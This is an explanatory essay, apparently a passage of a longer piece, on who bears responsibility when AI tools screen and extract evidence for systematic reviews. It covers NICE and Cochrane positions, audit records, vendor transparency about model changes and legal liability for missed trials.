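NICE's policy covers evidence that drug companies and outside assessment groups submit. In *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*, NICE calls for "augmentation, not replacement, of human involvement" and a "capable and informed human in the loop". The organisation that submits the evidence must declare its use of AI, explain why it chose the method and remain accountable for the content. In *How this position statement was developed*, NICE lists screening as a possible use of AI and extraction as a less established one, but stresses that listing a use does not mean endorsing it.

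This rule makes a company responsible for an AI search of the evidence on its own product, so the company could gain from an error it is supposed to prevent. An outside group may check the submission, but if it uses a similar model, it may miss the same trial that the company's search missed.

NICE also uses AI in its own work. According to its public record for the *Cochrane Randomised Controlled Trials (RCT) Classifier*, NICE sends titles and abstracts to a model maintained at University College London and receives a probability score for each one. Responsibility for a missed trial could therefore be shared by a guideline body, the university that runs the model and the people who decide how to use the scores.

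NICE staff seem more willing to use AI for screening abstracts than for later steps. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence tools for the consideration of automation or augmentation*, a November 2026 conference abstract, McFarlane, Casey and colleagues examined 107 studies and found that AI-assisted title and abstract screening had consistently high sensitivity. Results for full-text screening, data extraction and risk of bias were inconsistent, and only nine of the studies covered full texts.

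NICE's position may change. The February 2026 slides *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026) include complete literature reviews "without human intervention" in a vision of the future of health technology assessment.

Canada's Drug Agency drew on NICE's statement in writing its own. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* describes the Canadian statement as encouraging judicious use of AI only where it adds value. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, where Lenkewitz works, already allows validated classifiers.

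In the United States, a committee of the National Academies is updating the national standards for systematic reviews and was still hearing evidence about AI in late April 2026. Thomas and Hair proposed that the committee adopt Cochrane's four expectations: author responsibility, proof that the AI does not harm the review, full reporting and human oversight.

### Responsibility for decisions nobody read

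It seems unfair to hold people responsible for a decision they neither made nor saw. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), which concerns AI that advises doctors, states the underlying principle that accountability depends on what each party can know and control. It cites an American Medical Association proposal to share responsibility among the developers, the hospital and the clinician.

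Review authors already answer for decisions they never saw. In a conventional review, the lead author may not have read any of the thousands of abstracts that two colleagues excluded, and the statistician may not have read any abstracts at all. This is reasonable because the lead author can choose and train the screeners, ask them to explain a decision, and expect them to share the responsibility. A team can also choose and test an AI, but the AI cannot share responsibility, so the authors bear all of it.

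Authors can accept the duty to correct an error whatever its cause, even if they are not to blame for it. If somebody reports the missing pneumonia trial, the authors can correct the review, explain what happened and warn the guideline panel. Blame should depend on what they could have known and done.

If a review team tested its AI on a fair sample and reread some of the exclusions but still missed a relevant trial, it deserves about as much blame as two careful reviewers who overlooked a vague abstract. A team that accepted the AI's exclusions without any testing deserves much more blame, even if its report describes "human oversight". If the vendor changed the model without telling anyone after the team had validated it, most of the blame belongs to the vendor.

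Sharing responsibility more widely could delay corrections. A panel that discovers an error needs someone to contact, and if authors, vendor and publisher were all equally responsible, each might wait for the others. Full responsibility also gives authors a strong reason to choose their tools carefully, although they can't consider information that a vendor keeps secret. Authors should probably remain responsible for correcting the review, while vendors have separate, enforceable duties.

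Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues (2026) likewise insist in *GUEST*, their guidelines for software engineering reviews, that researchers take responsibility for validating every step and its results. But they do not say whether a validated AI could replace one of two human reviewers, or how closely it would have to agree with humans to justify this.

### Keeping a record that people can check

If the team had saved each decision with the AI's stated reason, the model version, the date and the instructions, it could look up the pneumonia trial in minutes. It might find that the AI rejected the trial because the abstract didn't name pneumonia, and then search for other records rejected for the same reason. Without these records, the team might have to screen everything again.

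*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* compares this kind of review to a morbidity and mortality conference, where hospital staff go through a death or complication step by step. The comparison is inexact because doctors can usually explain what they were thinking. Kitchenham and colleagues point out that most language models produce plausible answers without showing how they reached them, and that companies tend to keep the models' internal reasoning private. Systems that carry out a whole evidence review do not always show users the results of each stage, so a team might not be able to tell whether the AI lost the trial while searching or screening.

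A version number doesn't fully identify the tool either. Companies announce major new models, but Kitchenham and colleagues warn that vendors can change safety filters, hidden instructions and the way the software reads PDF files daily or even hourly without public notice. A team that validates an AI in March and uses it for an update in June may in effect be using a different tool.

The team could guard against this by running the AI on the validation records again after screening ends and comparing the two sets of decisions. Some differences are normal. In the review of the social meaning of gaze, two runs of the same model a day apart disagreed on about 8% of records. If far more decisions changed, or the changes clustered around one criterion, the team would have reason to investigate before anyone used the results.

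### What vendors owe

Flemyng and colleagues call on developers to publish clear information about how their tools work, full reports of their tests, and the tools' limitations and biases. A review team can refuse to use a tool whose developer doesn't comply, but it cannot force the developer to publish anything.

*Beyond evaluation*, a paper from Covidence, which sells widely used review software, describes a feature that would have automatically marked records as ineligible. The feature's average sensitivity was 98.6%, just above the 98% minimum that Covidence had set after surveying users, but sensitivity ranged from 65.7% to 100% across reviews. At 65.7%, a review with 20 eligible studies would lose about seven.

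Covidence did not release the screening feature, because a wrongly excluded study could compromise a review's conclusions and people would only be auditing the AI's decisions. It did release a feature that suggests who funded a study, since an error there would do less harm and a person must accept or reject each suggestion. This seems a sensible way to decide, but another company could release a similar screening feature and advertise only its average performance. Publishing the worst results as well would let review authors judge the risk. Covidence says in *How we evaluate AI models for evidence synthesis* that it publishes the range of performance across reviews for each of its live AI features.

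Large organisations can negotiate stronger protection. Cochrane has legally binding agreements with the two companies in its CESAR study, covering areas such as data protection and intellectual property. A contract could also require the vendor to give notice of model changes and to keep the validated version available until the review is finished. An ordinary team usually has to accept a vendor's standard terms, which may let the vendor train its models on the team's uploads.

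### Legal liability

The legal duties in the joint statement concern matters such as copyright, licensing, confidentiality and data protection. Flemyng and colleagues do not discuss who would compensate a patient harmed by a recommendation based on an AI's mistake. The American Medical Association's proposal covers AI that hospitals use to care for patients, which can harm them much more directly than AI that screens abstracts.

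A patient who suffered a serious side effect from the pneumonia drug would probably struggle to hold the review's authors or the AI's vendor liable. The patient might have to show that the missing trial would have changed the recommendation, that their doctor prescribed the drug because of the recommendation, that the drug caused the injury and that a competent team would have found the trial. Each of these would be harder to prove because the panel and the doctor also used their own judgment. A detailed audit trail could help either side by showing that the team tested the AI properly or that the team ignored a warning.

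Even a successful claim would come too late to protect other patients taking the drug. They need a prompt correction that reaches the guideline panel, but the joint statement has no procedure for alerting panels to an AI error found after publication. Authors could alert panels themselves by checking which guidelines cite their review and sending each panel the missing trial with a recalculated result.
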